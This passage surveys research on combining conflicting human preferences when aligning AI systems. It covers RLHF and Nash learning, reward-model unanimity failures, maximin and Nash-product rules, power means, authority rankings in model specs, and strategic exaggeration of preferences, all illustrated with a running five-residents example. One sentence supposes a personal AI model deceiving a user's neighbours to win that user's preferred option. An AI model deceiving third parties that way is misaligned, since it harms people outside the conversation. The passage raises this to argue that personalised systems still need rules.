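In Nash learning, which Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed in 2023, developers train a model to predict which of two responses people will prefer, rather than to assign each response a reward. They then look for a policy (a rule for choosing responses, which may involve chance) that wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. In practice, they find it by having the policy compete against versions of itself.

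If one response beats all the others head to head, as C does for the residents, the policy always produces it. In the earlier example of three people who rank X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y, each option beats one rival and loses to the other, so the policy picks each a third of the time. A single scale of rewards can't represent such a cycle.

The proof of the η/2 guarantee is short. The policy with the highest average utility is one of the possible opponents, so the Nash policy must win at least half its comparisons against it. On the choice curve, small gaps have the most effect for their size, at a rate of η/4 per unit of utility, while a gap of 1 moves the chance by only σ(η) − ½. Gölz and colleagues use these two facts to show that

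(Nash policy's chance of winning) − ½ ≤ (η/4) × (its average utility) − (σ(η) − ½) × (best average utility)

The left side is at least 0, so the best average utility is at most (η/4) ÷ (σ(η) − ½) times the Nash policy's. This factor is 5 when η is 10 and 1.02 when η is 0.5, which agrees with the earlier finding that erratic choices follow the sum quite closely. The proof for standard RLHF uses the same step twice, so its upper bound is the square of this one, or 25 when η is 10.

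The better guarantee does little for Resident 5. If A and B are the only options, Nash learning picks A, which wins 58.5 per cent of the comparisons, even though B's total utility is 2.5 times as large. The guarantee also depends on capping everyone's utilities at 1. Raising the cap has the same effect as raising η, so the guarantee weakens as the strongest preferences get stronger.

Standard RLHF does much worse in the last column because the responses annotators compare may differ from those the system can produce. In an example from Gölz and colleagues, almost every comparison includes a popular response c. A tiny minority loves b, while the large majority gets a little utility from a and none from b. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets the higher reward. If the starting model almost never produces c, and training must keep the system close to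 that model, the trained system has to choose between a and b. It picks b, although a has a far higher average utility.

This requires an extreme mismatch between the comparisons and the starting model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad standard RLHF can be when the two match. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues, subtitled *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, which suggests a less negative conclusion. These are all worst-case results, and they don't measure how much welfare existing systems lose.

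### How a reward model can overrule everyone

If every annotator prefers one response to another, the reward model should give the preferred response a higher reward. It does so if each response can have any reward, since Borda's rule respects unanimity. But a real reward model has to score responses that weren't in its training data, so it calculates rewards from the responses' features, and changing one response's reward changes others too.

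In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. They proved that a linear reward fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss, or almost any other convex loss, can rank one response below another even when every annotator prefers the first. The fitted reward can also contradict the majority on some pairs even when a different linear reward would match the majority on every pair.

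Their construction needs only two features. Three responses a, b and c have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). Two thirds of the annotators score a response by adding its two features, so they rank a first, then b, then c. The rest care only about the first feature and want it as low as possible, so they rank the responses in reverse. The annotators split two to one on every pair, so the best fit puts b's reward halfway between those of a and c. A weighted sum of the features can do this only if the second feature has a weight of zero.

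Suppose each response also has a near-identical copy, which barely changes the weights, and the copy of c has features (−0.01, 0.02). Both groups prefer this copy to c, the first because its features add up to 0.01 instead of 0, and the second because its first feature is lower. But the fitted reward depends almost entirely on the first feature, with a positive weight, so it ranks the copy below c.

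*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains why this happens. When annotators disagree, a large difference in reward adds a large loss for every comparison that goes the other way, so the fit has a limited total amount of reward difference to distribute. Most of it goes to comparisons that are common or involve large differences in features, and a unanimous preference about a small, unusual difference may get none.

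A more flexible reward model doesn't necessarily help. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that unanimity can still fail if the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably bounded weights and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two. They also proved that, under suitable assumptions, unanimity holds for linear rewards when the compared pairs differ in every direction equally often and by the same amount. Developers could therefore try to prevent the problem by choosing more balanced comparisons, but even then the fitted reward may contradict the majority.

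Hundreds of annotators will rarely agree unanimously, but Hollender and Kraiczy argue that the problem still matters because developers often judge responses by a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. If each principle counts as a voter, a response that is better on all three could still get a lower reward than a worse one. That would be hard to defend under any view about preference strength.

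Ge and colleagues designed an alternative rule that respects both unanimity and a consistent majority, but it assumes that some linear reward can reproduce each annotator's ranking. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop this assumption. They note that three responses whose only feature has values 0, 1 and 2 can be ranked in six ways, but a linear reward can produce only two of those rankings. So they add a correction to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies all unanimous preferences, as well as the majority's preferences when those contain no cycles.

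The corrections exist only for responses in the training data, so developers can't use them to score new ones. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also penalise the linear part for each preference it gets wrong on its own. On a real dataset of deliberations with labels from individual annotators, the resulting linear reward violated 16 per cent fewer unanimous and majority preferences than a linear Bradley–Terry fit. The improvement is modest, but it shows that such violations occur outside constructed examples.

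### Recovering more information about strength

Aouad and colleagues keep single anonymous comparisons but change the loss. Their sign estimator fits rewards that rank the preferred response first in as many comparisons as possible, regardless of how large the difference in reward is. It recovers the ranking by average utility if people's preferences are spread symmetrically around that average, so that for everyone who likes a response more than average, someone else likes it less by the same amount. The majority then always prefers the response with the higher average utility.

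This symmetry breaks when a minority has intense preferences and nobody is equally extreme on the other side. If four neighbours prefer A by 1 and resident 5 prefers B by 10, the sign estimator picks A, as the standard fit does. Aouad and colleagues criticise the standard fit with a similar example, in which 70 per cent of users slightly prefer a response and 30 per cent hate it, but their own estimator would make the same mistake.

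They tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated personas, each based on a real person's answers to a long survey. The language model GPT-4o-mini estimated how likely each persona was to prefer one answer over the other in 43,834 pairs. Compared with the standard fit, the sign estimator cut disagreement with the personas' average utility from about 12 per cent to 8 per cent, even though the personas' preferences did not satisfy the symmetry assumption. It also did better than a method that sorted annotators into groups. But no human supplied the labels, and two personas' chances of preferring a response typically differed by only about 10 percentage points, so the test provides little evidence about intense minorities.

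A second approach is to ask each annotator for two comparisons. If we could ask the five residents about A and B twice and get independent answers, each resident's two answers would agree 69 per cent of the time on average. In the group whose members all prefer A by 0.34, they would agree only 51 per cent of the time, so this would distinguish the two groups. Real people may repeat their first answer, which is one reason to ask about different pairs.

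Halpern and colleagues report that Chidambaram and colleagues proved results of this kind, as did Ge and colleagues in a second paper. If utilities are linear in known features, two comparisons per annotator are enough, under mild conditions, to work out how many people have each type of preference. Developers could then maximise the sum of utilities or follow a more egalitarian rule. But Ge and colleagues assume that people always pick the response they prefer, so their method, like the lottery method, can't put different people's utilities on a common scale.

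Developers could also show annotators three responses and ask for the best. If people who like one response also tend to like another, the two will split those supporters when both are among the three. Separate pairwise comparisons can't reveal this overlap. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues proved that best-of-three answers identify the pattern of preferences almost completely, again under conditions on its structure. Halpern and colleagues report mathematical results for both two comparisons and best-of-three queries, but no tests with human annotators.

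Response times may be the most direct measure of preference strength. Echenique and colleagues use the drift-diffusion model, a standard psychological model of decisions, in which a person accumulates noisy evidence for one option or the other and decides when it reaches a threshold. The evidence builds up faster when the preference is stronger. If we ignore response times, the model gives the same choice probabilities as Bradley–Terry.

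Response times still vary with preference strength when a choice is nearly certain. With the threshold that matches the residents' choice probabilities, a neighbour would take about 4.6 times as long as resident 5 to choose between A and B. Doubling resident 5's utility gap from 10 to 20 would halve the decision time but hardly change the chance of picking B. Echenique and colleagues derive a weight for each response time such that the weighted choices average out to the population's average utility gap, even if each anonymous annotator makes only one choice.

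The method assumes that everyone has the same threshold, so a hasty annotator would appear to have strong preferences. It also assumes that the same utility gap makes evidence build up equally fast in everyone, an interpersonal comparison that the times can't confirm. Reading time is another difficulty, because an annotator may take minutes to read two long answers from a language model and only a moment to choose between them. Echenique and colleagues discuss adjustments for reading time and for unequal thresholds, but these add assumptions.

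They tested the method on simulated data and on a real dataset in which people chose between smaller rewards soon and larger rewards later. It matched a version given the true threshold, while a method that used only choices stayed biased however much data it had. Standard datasets for training language models don't record response times, so the method has not been tested on the long and varied texts that annotators compare. Recording the times would take almost no effort, although annotators who knew they were being timed could gain influence by answering faster.

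## Aggregation rules that limit any one party's influence

Suppose response times let developers recover the full strength of each resident's preferences. If the system adds up these strengths, it picks B again, and the four neighbours lose to resident 5. Developers could instead keep the measurements but replace the sum with a rule that prevents any resident from winning on strength of preference alone.

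### Maximin

Maximin ranks each option by the utility of whoever does worst under it, so it picks C for the five residents. Raising resident 5's utility for B from 10 to 1,000 would make no difference, because the neighbours would still get 0 from B.

But maximin gives power to whoever is worst off, however weak their preference. Suppose a sixth resident gets 0.1 from C and nothing from A or B, and the system finds another option, F, that gives all six residents 0.2.

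| | A | B | C | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residents 1 to 4, each | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Resident 5 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 0.2 |
| Resident 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Lowest utility | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Total utility | 4 | 10 | 8.9 | 1.2 |

Maximin now picks F instead of C. One party again decides for everyone, even though it has little at stake. Resident 6 gains 0.1, while each neighbour loses 0.5 and resident 5 loses 5.8. The total falls from 8.9 to 1.2, and the rule would make the same choice if a million other residents had to give up as much.

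A defender can reply that resident 6 is so badly off that even a small gain for them should come first. This is persuasive if a utility of 0.1 means hunger, but less so if resident 6 is just hard to please. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* explains that Rawls wanted social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged most, and that he meant this as a principle for society's basic institutions. It doesn't follow that every shared decision should go to whoever likes the options least.

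Maximin can also reward ill will. In the earlier example of four people who like cake and a fifth who wants to hurt them, suppose the fifth is so bitter that the others' cake leaves him at −2. The lesser harm leaves each of the four at −1 and the fifth at 3. Maximin picks the harm because the worst-off person is then at −1 instead of −2. A designer who wants to protect the four would still need a filter or a right.

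### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, brought maximin into RLHF. Their method has three steps:

1. Assign each annotator to the group whose reward model best predicts that annotator's choices.
2. Refit each group's reward model to its members' comparisons, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. At each step of training, find the group with the lowest expected reward and adjust the language model to raise it.

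They first tested the method by training GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the comparisons, a simulated majority of 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20 per cent preferred short ones. With a single reward model, GPT-2 learned to write positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. With maximin, its reviews were both positive and short. This is encouraging, but a review can easily be both, so the two groups conflicted much less than the residents do.

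A larger test used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 in place of human annotators. When two groups had equal numbers of users, a single reward model predicted 67 per cent of one group's choices and 70 per cent of the other's. When the first group was ten times as large, the figures were 72 and 42 per cent, which is worse than chance for the minority. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers with those of the original model. The maximin model won 60 per cent of comparisons by the minority's standards and 57.5 per cent by the majority's, against 45 and 55 per cent for a model trained on the ten-to-one data. Maximin did not lower the majority's win rate, but the test used only 50 prompts and no human judges.

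Training on comparisons also makes it hard to tell which group is worst off. As with the residents' utilities, if 5 were added to all of one group's rewards, they would fit its choices equally well, but a different group might look worst off. Developers need another way to judge when two groups are equally satisfied.

Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. They found that maximin brought the minority close to parity only when it made up at least about 20 per cent of the annotators. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a small group gets an inaccurate model, and training then optimises for preferences the group may not have. They instead learn the features that matter to people from everyone's data, and use each group's own data only to estimate how much it cares about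 each feature. This raised win rates by up to 20 per cent compared with the original method. The approach should help most when the groups have a lot in common.

### The Nash product

John Nash's work on bargaining in 1950 led to a rule that multiplies people's gains instead of adding them up:

score = (U₁ − d₁) × (U₂ − d₂) × … × (Uₙ − dₙ)

Here dᵢ is person i's utility at the disagreement point. The rule considers only options that leave nobody worse off than at that point. If all five residents get 0 without an agreement, A scores 1⁴ × 0 = 0, B scores 0⁴ × 10 = 0, and C scores 0.7⁴ × 6 = 1.44, so C wins.

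The Nash product doesn't require a common scale. If we multiply all of resident 5's utilities by a positive number c, the utility of the disagreement point is multiplied by c as well, so resident 5's gain from an option becomes cU₅ − cd₅ = c(U₅ − d₅). Every option's score is multiplied by c, and the options stay in the same order. Adding a constant to all of resident 5's utilities doesn't change the scores, because the constant cancels out in the subtraction. *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (2026) gives the same proof for a system that matches people with options.

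The system can therefore pick C without knowing k, the ratio between resident 5's preference strength and a neighbour's. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) recommends the Nash product for sharing resources partly for this reason, arguing that different users' needs probably can't be measured on a universal scale.

However, the designer has to choose a disagreement point, and that choice can settle the result.

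| What happens without an agreement | Each neighbour's utility | Resident 5's utility | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets anything | 0 | 0 | C |
| The system picks A, B or C at random | 0.57 | 5.33 | C |
| A continues | 1 | 0 | A |
| B continues | 0 | 10 | B |

*Multi-Dimensional Matching* uses the random pick. If A or B is already in place, any change makes someone worse off, so the rule keeps it. A party that decides what happens without an agreement can therefore control the outcome, and threats work the same way.

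*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic games, measures each player's gain relative to that player's lowest payoff. This avoids predicting what would happen without an agreement, but it makes the result depend on which options are listed, as range normalisation does. In the earlier example, someone added an option E worth −9 to each neighbour and 0 to resident 5. With gains measured from the lowest payoffs, B now scores 9⁴ × 10 = 65,610 and C scores 9.7⁴ × 6 ≈ 53,118, so adding E, which nobody wants, changes the choice from C to B.

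Small changes in the disagreement point also matter if the system can choose by lottery. When everyone would get 0 without an agreement, maximizing the Nash product gives A a one-third chance and C a two-thirds chance. If each neighbour could get 0.4 without an agreement, A's chance rises to 60 per cent. The neighbours gain influence because they have less to lose from walking away, even though they care about A no more than before.

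The Nash product handles resident 6 better than maximin does. With everyone starting from 0, C scores 1.44 × 0.1 = 0.144 and F scores 0.2⁶ = 0.000064, so the system keeps C. The rule compares gains proportionally, so doubling resident 6's gain does not make up for dividing resident 5's by 30. But if resident 6 got nothing from C, C would score 0 and F would win.

Anyone who gains nothing from an option can therefore veto it, as long as some other option benefits everyone. *GTAlign* (2025) deliberately adopts this feature by training an assistant on the square root of the product of the user's welfare and the model's own, so that neglecting either side reduces the score to zero. This seems a reasonable way to prevent neglect between two parties, but among a million, someone will almost always gain nothing.

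The main objection is that the rule ignores how much people have at stake. If resident 5 needs B for medical reasons and k is 1,000, the Nash product still picks C. This compromise is better for resident 5 than A, which range normalisation picks, but the rule would give the same compromise to someone who wanted B only slightly.

### One family of rules

The sum, the Nash product and maximin all belong to a family called power means. If each g is one person's gain from the disagreement point, the power mean is

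M = ((g₁ᵖ + g₂ᵖ + … + gₙᵖ) ÷ n)^(1/p)

Setting p to 1 gives the ordinary average, which ranks options in the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, M approaches the geometric mean, which ranks them in the same order as the Nash product. As p falls towards minus infinity, M approaches the lowest gain.

The number p also determines how much the strength of a preference counts. Multiplying one person's gains by ten multiplies that person's term in the formula by 10ᵖ.

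| p | Rule | Effect of tenfold strength on a person's weight | Choice for the five residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sum | 10 times | B |
| 0.5 | Between the sum and the Nash product | 3.2 times | C |
| 0 | Nash product | None | C |
| −1 | Between the Nash product and maximin | One tenth | C |
| Minus infinity | Maximin | Only the lowest gain counts | C |

The system switches from B to C once p falls below about 0.9, so even a slight move away from the sum helps the neighbours. But if p is above 0, a strong enough preference can still prevail. If B were worth 1,000 to resident 5 and C were worth 600, the system would pick B until p fell to about 0.42. The strength of one person's preferences relative to other people's stops mattering only when p is 0. Below 0, caring more about everything reduces a person's influence, and people with small gains have the most influence. In the case with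 resident 6, the system switches from C to F once p falls below about −2.5.

A designer who wants preference strength to count, but less than proportionally, could therefore choose a p between 0 and 1. This again requires a common scale, but errors in the scale matter less than for the sum. If p is 0.5 and k is wrong by a factor of ten, resident 5's weight is wrong by a factor of only 3.2.

Choosing p = 0.5 over p = 0.3 is hard to justify. *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, by Shapira, Xiong and Singh, describes two ways to avoid guessing. One is to estimate the rule from people's past decisions, but this carries over any unfairness in those decisions. The other is to train a small set of systems so that, for any rule in a wide range, at least one of them does nearly as well as possible. People can then compare the results before committing to a rule. For the residents,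 two systems, one that picks B and one that picks C, would be enough for every p from 1 down to minus infinity.

Developers have also trained language models with a different adjustable rule, which Park and colleagues introduced in 2024:

combined reward = (1 ÷ α) × log(average of e^(α × reward))

This rule approaches the average as α approaches 0, the minimum as α becomes very negative, and the maximum as α becomes very large. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF* (2025) compared versions of the rule in a setting where each group scores the model's outputs without sharing its data. In one test, training on the minimum left the worst-served group with a score of about 0.28, while the adjustable rule gave it 0.31. The difference is small, but it shows that training on the minimum does not always produce the best result for the worst-served group.

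A likely cause, according to *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), is that training on the minimum uses only one group's scores at each step. The paper's method gives every group some weight, but more to groups that have scored badly in recent training. If one group's running average is 0.5 and another's is 0.6, the first gets about 2.7 times the weight of the second. The method raised the worst group's score by up to 28 per cent compared with averaging, and in most tests it gave a higher average score than training on the minimum. The models were small, with at most three billion parameters, and the groups' preferences came from a program that predicted survey answers.

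### What people choose

In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people in the United States to choose between the sum and the Nash product without naming either. Participants read about three proposals for a local health department, each of which would benefit three equally large groups by different amounts, and picked the "best compromise". The benefits were lower costs, shorter waits, shorter journeys or longer lives.

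In one example, the first proposal saves one group 51 dollars per medical visit and the other two groups 1 dollar each. The second saves the groups 1, 101 and 101 dollars, and the third saves each group 51 dollars. Maximising the sum selects the second proposal, which saves 203 dollars in total against 153 for the third. Maximising the Nash product selects the third, because its product is 51 × 51 × 51 = 132,651, while the second's is 1 × 101 × 101 = 10,201.

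Four sets of 102 participants saw different charts, or none. Each set gave 216 answers to cases where the Nash product and the sum disagreed. Without charts, participants followed the Nash product in 54 per cent of answers and the sum in 17 per cent, where guessing would give 33 per cent for each. With charts, they followed the Nash product in 67 to 76 per cent of answers and the sum in 11 to 18 per cent. They preferred the Nash product even when the only chart represented the sum as an area. Participants also preferred the Nash product to maximin when the two disagreed.

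The results without charts should be treated with some caution because many participants may not have understood the numbers. When the sum and the Nash product favoured the same proposal, only 42 per cent of answers given without charts chose it. Asking for a "compromise" may also have encouraged people to choose balanced proposals.

The study's results are compatible with utilitarianism, because participants saw dollars and minutes rather than utilities. A utilitarian who thinks that each extra dollar matters less than the one before could also choose 51 dollars for everyone. As Moore and colleagues note, maximising the Nash product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of people's outcomes. The study therefore supports multiplying benefits such as dollars saved, but it doesn't show what people would choose if resident 5's preference were ten times as strong.

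They also estimated that the two rules disagree in 15 per cent of cases in Value Kaleidoscope, a dataset of moral dilemmas and the values that bear on them, but in only 0.7 per cent of cases from the Moral Machine, a large survey about self-driving cars. These figures are rough because they depend on how one turns each dataset into utilities.

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and seven co-authors tested maximin more directly, in five online studies with 2,508 participants. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for money, with help from an AI assistant. Some positions had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether the assistant should help the worst-off members or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the most. Some participants knew their own position when they chose,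 and others chose behind the veil.

| Study | Participants | What was different | Effect of the veil on the odds of helping the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 239 | Basic version | 9.3 times |
| 2 | 890 | Larger repeat | 2.6 times |
| 3 | 891 | Participants played the game in real time | 2.2 times |
| 4 | 253 | Participants knew the other players were bots | 4.5 times |
| 5 | 235 | Neutral labels replaced the descriptions of the principles | No clear effect |

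The researchers then gave participants a new position and asked them to choose again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now stood to lose by it. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen behind the veil to maximise the harvest, only 29 per cent kept that principle when it stopped benefiting them.

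These results fit Rawls's view of what people would choose behind a veil better than Harsanyi's. They also suggest that participants were not just avoiding risk. In the first study, whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in what they chose, while their attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying choices they made for other reasons. The fifth study also suggests that the description "most disadvantaged" influenced what participants chose.

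Participants could choose only between two principles, so the studies don't show that people want strict maximin. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and colleagues, people favoured a high total combined with a guaranteed minimum for the worst-off. That fits Moore and colleagues' finding that people prefer the Nash product to maximin. Most people seem willing to give up some of the total to protect whoever does worst, but probably not nearly all of it for resident 6.

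### Fixing the weights in advance

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and a judge that gives a single score to a plan for several people has to weigh their preferences somehow. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do this consistently. They wrote 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people, then made 55 versions of each that changed the wording or order but not the plan. A consistent judge would give every version the same score.

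Three recent models did not. In one case, changing the order in which the plan discussed three travellers raised a score from 3.5 to 5.5 out of 10. For plans of medium or high quality, the variance of the scores was nearly twice as large with eight travellers as with two.

To find out how much of this came from the weights, the researchers had one judge, Gemini-3-Flash, state how satisfied each traveller would be and how much weight each should get. The weights drifted from version to version, although the travellers and their needs stayed the same. Drift can change the result only when some people are more satisfied than others, because otherwise weight moves between people with the same score. For the five residents, a judge that starts with equal weights would switch from B to C if resident 5's weight fell from 20 per cent to below 15 per cent.

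With eight travellers, drift typically moved a plan's score by 14 per cent of the usual spread between scores, and occasionally by 38 per cent or more. That could reverse the order of two similar plans during training. But drift explained only 2 to 7 per cent of the variance overall, so most of the inconsistency had other sources, including the judge's estimates of how satisfied people would be.

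Zheng and colleagues then recalculated the scores with weights that stayed the same for every version. With equal weights, the variance fell from 0.96 to 0.72 for eight travellers but barely changed for two or five. Fixing the weights therefore helps mainly with large groups. It also lets people inspect the weights and argue about them, which may matter more than the reduction in noise.

The paper's own method, DecompR, gives more weight to people whose needs are harder to meet. It sets each traveller's weight before the judge sees any plan, based on a count of their strict requirements, softer preferences and conflicts with others. In the paper's example, a plan satisfies a demanding traveller 40 per cent and two easier ones 95 and 80 per cent. With equal weights, the plan scores 0.72. DecompR gives the demanding traveller two thirds of the weight, which lowers the score to 0.55.

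A travel-planning model trained on these scores achieved 7.07 for the group's overall utility on 650 new tasks, compared with 6.50 for a model trained on a judge's single score and 6.17 before this training. It scored 49.8 on fairness, while the single-score model fell from 48.1 to 46.4. The advantage in fairness was largest on the hardest tasks, at 11 per cent.

It isn't clear how much of this came from the extra weight, because DecompR also scores each traveller separately and checks facts such as prices with software, and the researchers did not train a version that did both with equal weights. Like maximin, the method can also give the most influence to the person who is hardest to please, which is a questionable basis for extra weight. A wheelchair user and a traveller with a long list of favourite restaurants may both be hard to satisfy, but only the wheelchair user has an obvious claim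 to more weight.

### Separate models for separate people

Sometimes nobody has to compromise. In the medical-records example, the system could give each group its own default. Developers can also train a separate model for each kind of user, or combine several models to suit one person's preferences.

Using separate rules for different groups can also reduce the cost of fairness. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) examined lending decisions in a German credit dataset. A lender that could set a different approval threshold for each social group could do as well as possible for the worst-off group and still keep about 98 per cent of its maximum profit. Removing all inequality between the groups cost more than a quarter of the profit. With one threshold for everyone, the lender could come close to removing the inequality only at a substantial loss. Rejected applicants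 may object to facing a different threshold from applicants in other groups.

Another option is to give each user several answers. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) shows that with k answers, a suitable method can guarantee a success rate of k/(k + 1). With one answer, up to half of users might prefer some particular alternative, while with three, at most a quarter would prefer that alternative to all three. This works for a poem or a recipe, where users can ignore the answers they don't like.

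Shapira and colleagues instead learn a collection of reward functions from anonymous comparisons. If 70 per cent of annotators prefer one response to another, 70 per cent of the reward functions should score that response higher. The system can then show users a range of responses, or pick one reward function at random and follow it.

None of this removes the conflict when one decision binds everyone. Even if each resident has a personal assistant, the assistants still have to settle on A, B or C. Following the preference of a randomly chosen resident would give A an 80 per cent chance and B 20 per cent. Each neighbour could then expect 0.8, slightly more than the 0.7 from C, but resident 5 could expect only 2, compared with 6 from C. In the cake example, the same method would give the four a one-in-five chance of a beating. Shapira and colleagues say that developers can remove extreme reward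 functions and still match the annotators closely, but this works only if few annotators hold them.

A personal model can also harm people who don't use it. If resident 5's assistant misled the neighbours to get B for resident 5, it would still be serving its user perfectly. Personalised systems therefore still need rules about how to treat everyone else.

### Ranking the parties by authority

AI companies already settle some conflicts by ranking the parties instead of weighing their preferences. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks them in a "chain of command". In the December 2025 version, OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products with the model, then those of users. Users can change many default behaviours, but they can't override a developer's instruction by wanting something more strongly.

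The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 sets a looser order of trust. Claude should generally trust Anthropic most, then operators (the businesses that deploy it), and then users. Operators may limit what Claude does for users, but may not turn it against users' basic interests. Claude should also consider people who give it no instructions but whom its actions affect.

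Under a strict ranking, the system doesn't have to measure anyone's preference strength or put it on a common scale. If the residents' landlord deploys the system and forbids B, resident 5's preference has no effect, whether its strength is 10 or 1,000. This makes the system predictable and protects it from users who insistently demand something harmful.

But a ranking also lets a weak preference at the top defeat a strong one below. To save a little money, the landlord might forbid B, even though resident 5 needs it to manage an illness. Because authority depends on a party's role rather than on what that party stands to lose, a ranking can be fair only if the parties at the top have a good claim to their position and firm limits on how they use it. A company that writes the ranking and puts itself first has to justify both its position and the limits on its authority.

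A ranking also doesn't resolve conflicts between parties of the same rank. If the landlord leaves the choice to the five residents, they all have the same rank as users, and the system still needs a way to choose between A, B and C.

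## Incentives to exaggerate preference strength

If the landlord leaves the choice to the residents, the system might ask each resident for their utilities and pick the option with the largest total. If everyone answers honestly, B wins with 10. But if residents 1 to 4 each report 3 for A instead of 1, A wins with 12. Any one of these four could also make A win by reporting more than 7 for A while everyone else answers honestly.

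Resident 5 can respond by reporting 13 for B, the neighbours can then report 4 each for A, and the reports can keep rising without limit. If the system caps reports at 10, each neighbour has a reason to report 10 for A, which then beats B by 40 to 10. The sum is now equivalent to a majority vote, and the reports no longer show how much anyone cares. A neighbour who honestly reports 1 while everyone else reports 10 has a tenth of their influence.

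People can't gain by scaling up all their utilities, because normalisation cancels it out. But they can still misreport the relative sizes of the gaps between their utilities. Suppose each neighbour values C at 0.8 instead of 0.7. After range normalisation, A scores 4 and C scores 3.2 + 0.6 = 3.8. If resident 5 claims to like C as much as B, C rises to 4.2 and wins, and resident 5 gets an option worth 6 to them instead of 0. Rescaling doesn't affect the Nash product either, but a neighbour can veto C by claiming to gain nothing from it.

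### What the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem rules out

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting, whatever other people report. A strategyproof rule that uses neither chance nor payments can't respond to the strength of preferences at all. Suppose a rule picks A if resident 5 reports a utility of 10 for B, and picks C if resident 5 reports 1,000. Both reports rank the three options in the same order, with C above A, so a resident whose true utility was 10 would report 1,000. The rule can remove this incentive only by picking the same option for both reports.

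Strategyproof rules of this kind can therefore use only rankings, and Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite showed in the 1970s that even rankings cause trouble. Their theorem applies under three conditions:

1. People may rank the options in any order.
2. At least three options can win, depending on the rankings.
3. The rule always picks a single option, without chance or payments.

Under these conditions, every strategyproof rule is a dictatorship, which always picks the favourite of one particular person. Under any other rule, someone could gain by lying in at least one situation. The theorem doesn't imply that people will often lie, and the person who could gain may not know enough about the other votes to recognise the opportunity.

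Relaxing any of the conditions can make truthful rules possible. With only two options, majority vote is strategyproof, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. With more options, truthful rules can still exist if people's preferences follow a simple pattern. Suppose five people choose a room temperature, and each likes a temperature less the further it is from their favourite. If their favourites are 18, 19, 20, 21 and 25 degrees, the median is 20. The person who wants 25 can report 40 without changing the median, but this would raise the average from 20.6 to 23.6. The textbook chapter *Aggregation* presents such median rules as one way around the theorem. The residents' preferences fit the pattern if we place C between A and B, and the median favourite is then A.

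Allowing voting rules to use chance adds only a narrow class of strategyproof rules. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a strategyproof voting rule that uses chance must be a lottery over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. Following a randomly chosen resident is one such lottery.

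### Averaging a majority and a minority

Averaging is a common way to combine many people's preferences, but people can manipulate it even when nobody can claim a stronger preference than anyone else. After the Moral Machine survey about self-driving cars, Noothigattu and colleagues proposed estimating the weight each respondent gives to each feature of an accident, then averaging these weights across respondents. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023), Feffer, Heidari and Lipton analysed this proposal with a mathematical model, without using the survey's data.

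The model has two groups, and everyone in a group has the same preferences. We can picture each group's weights as an arrow of length 1, whose direction shows which features the group cares about. The combined arrow is the average of the two, weighted by group size. The car scores each possible outcome with the combined arrow and picks the one with the higher score. If outcomes vary equally in every direction, two arrows disagree on a share of choices equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees.

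The formula gives the following results for a minority of 30 per cent.

| Angle between the groups | Choices on which they disagree | Disputes the minority wins if both are honest | Disputes the minority wins if both are strategic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 17% | 29.6% | 0% |
| 90° | 50% | 25.8% | 0% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 0% |
| 170° | 94% | 4.3% | No stable result |

Even with honest reports, the minority gets less than its 30 per cent share. It does worst when the groups disagree most, because two nearly opposite arrows mostly cancel out and the remainder points almost exactly where the majority wants.

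Strategic reports make this worse. Suppose the majority cares only about saving more lives and the minority only about protecting pedestrians. Honest reports give lives a weight of 0.7 and pedestrians a weight of 0.3. But the majority can pretend to oppose protecting pedestrians by reporting a weight of −0.43. Since 0.7 × −0.43 is about −0.3, this cancels the minority's contribution, and the car considers only the number of lives. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always find such a report. So in any equilibrium, meaning a pair of reports where neither group can do better by changing only its own, the majority wins every dispute. With a 30 per cent minority, an equilibrium exists only if the angle is below about 155 degrees.

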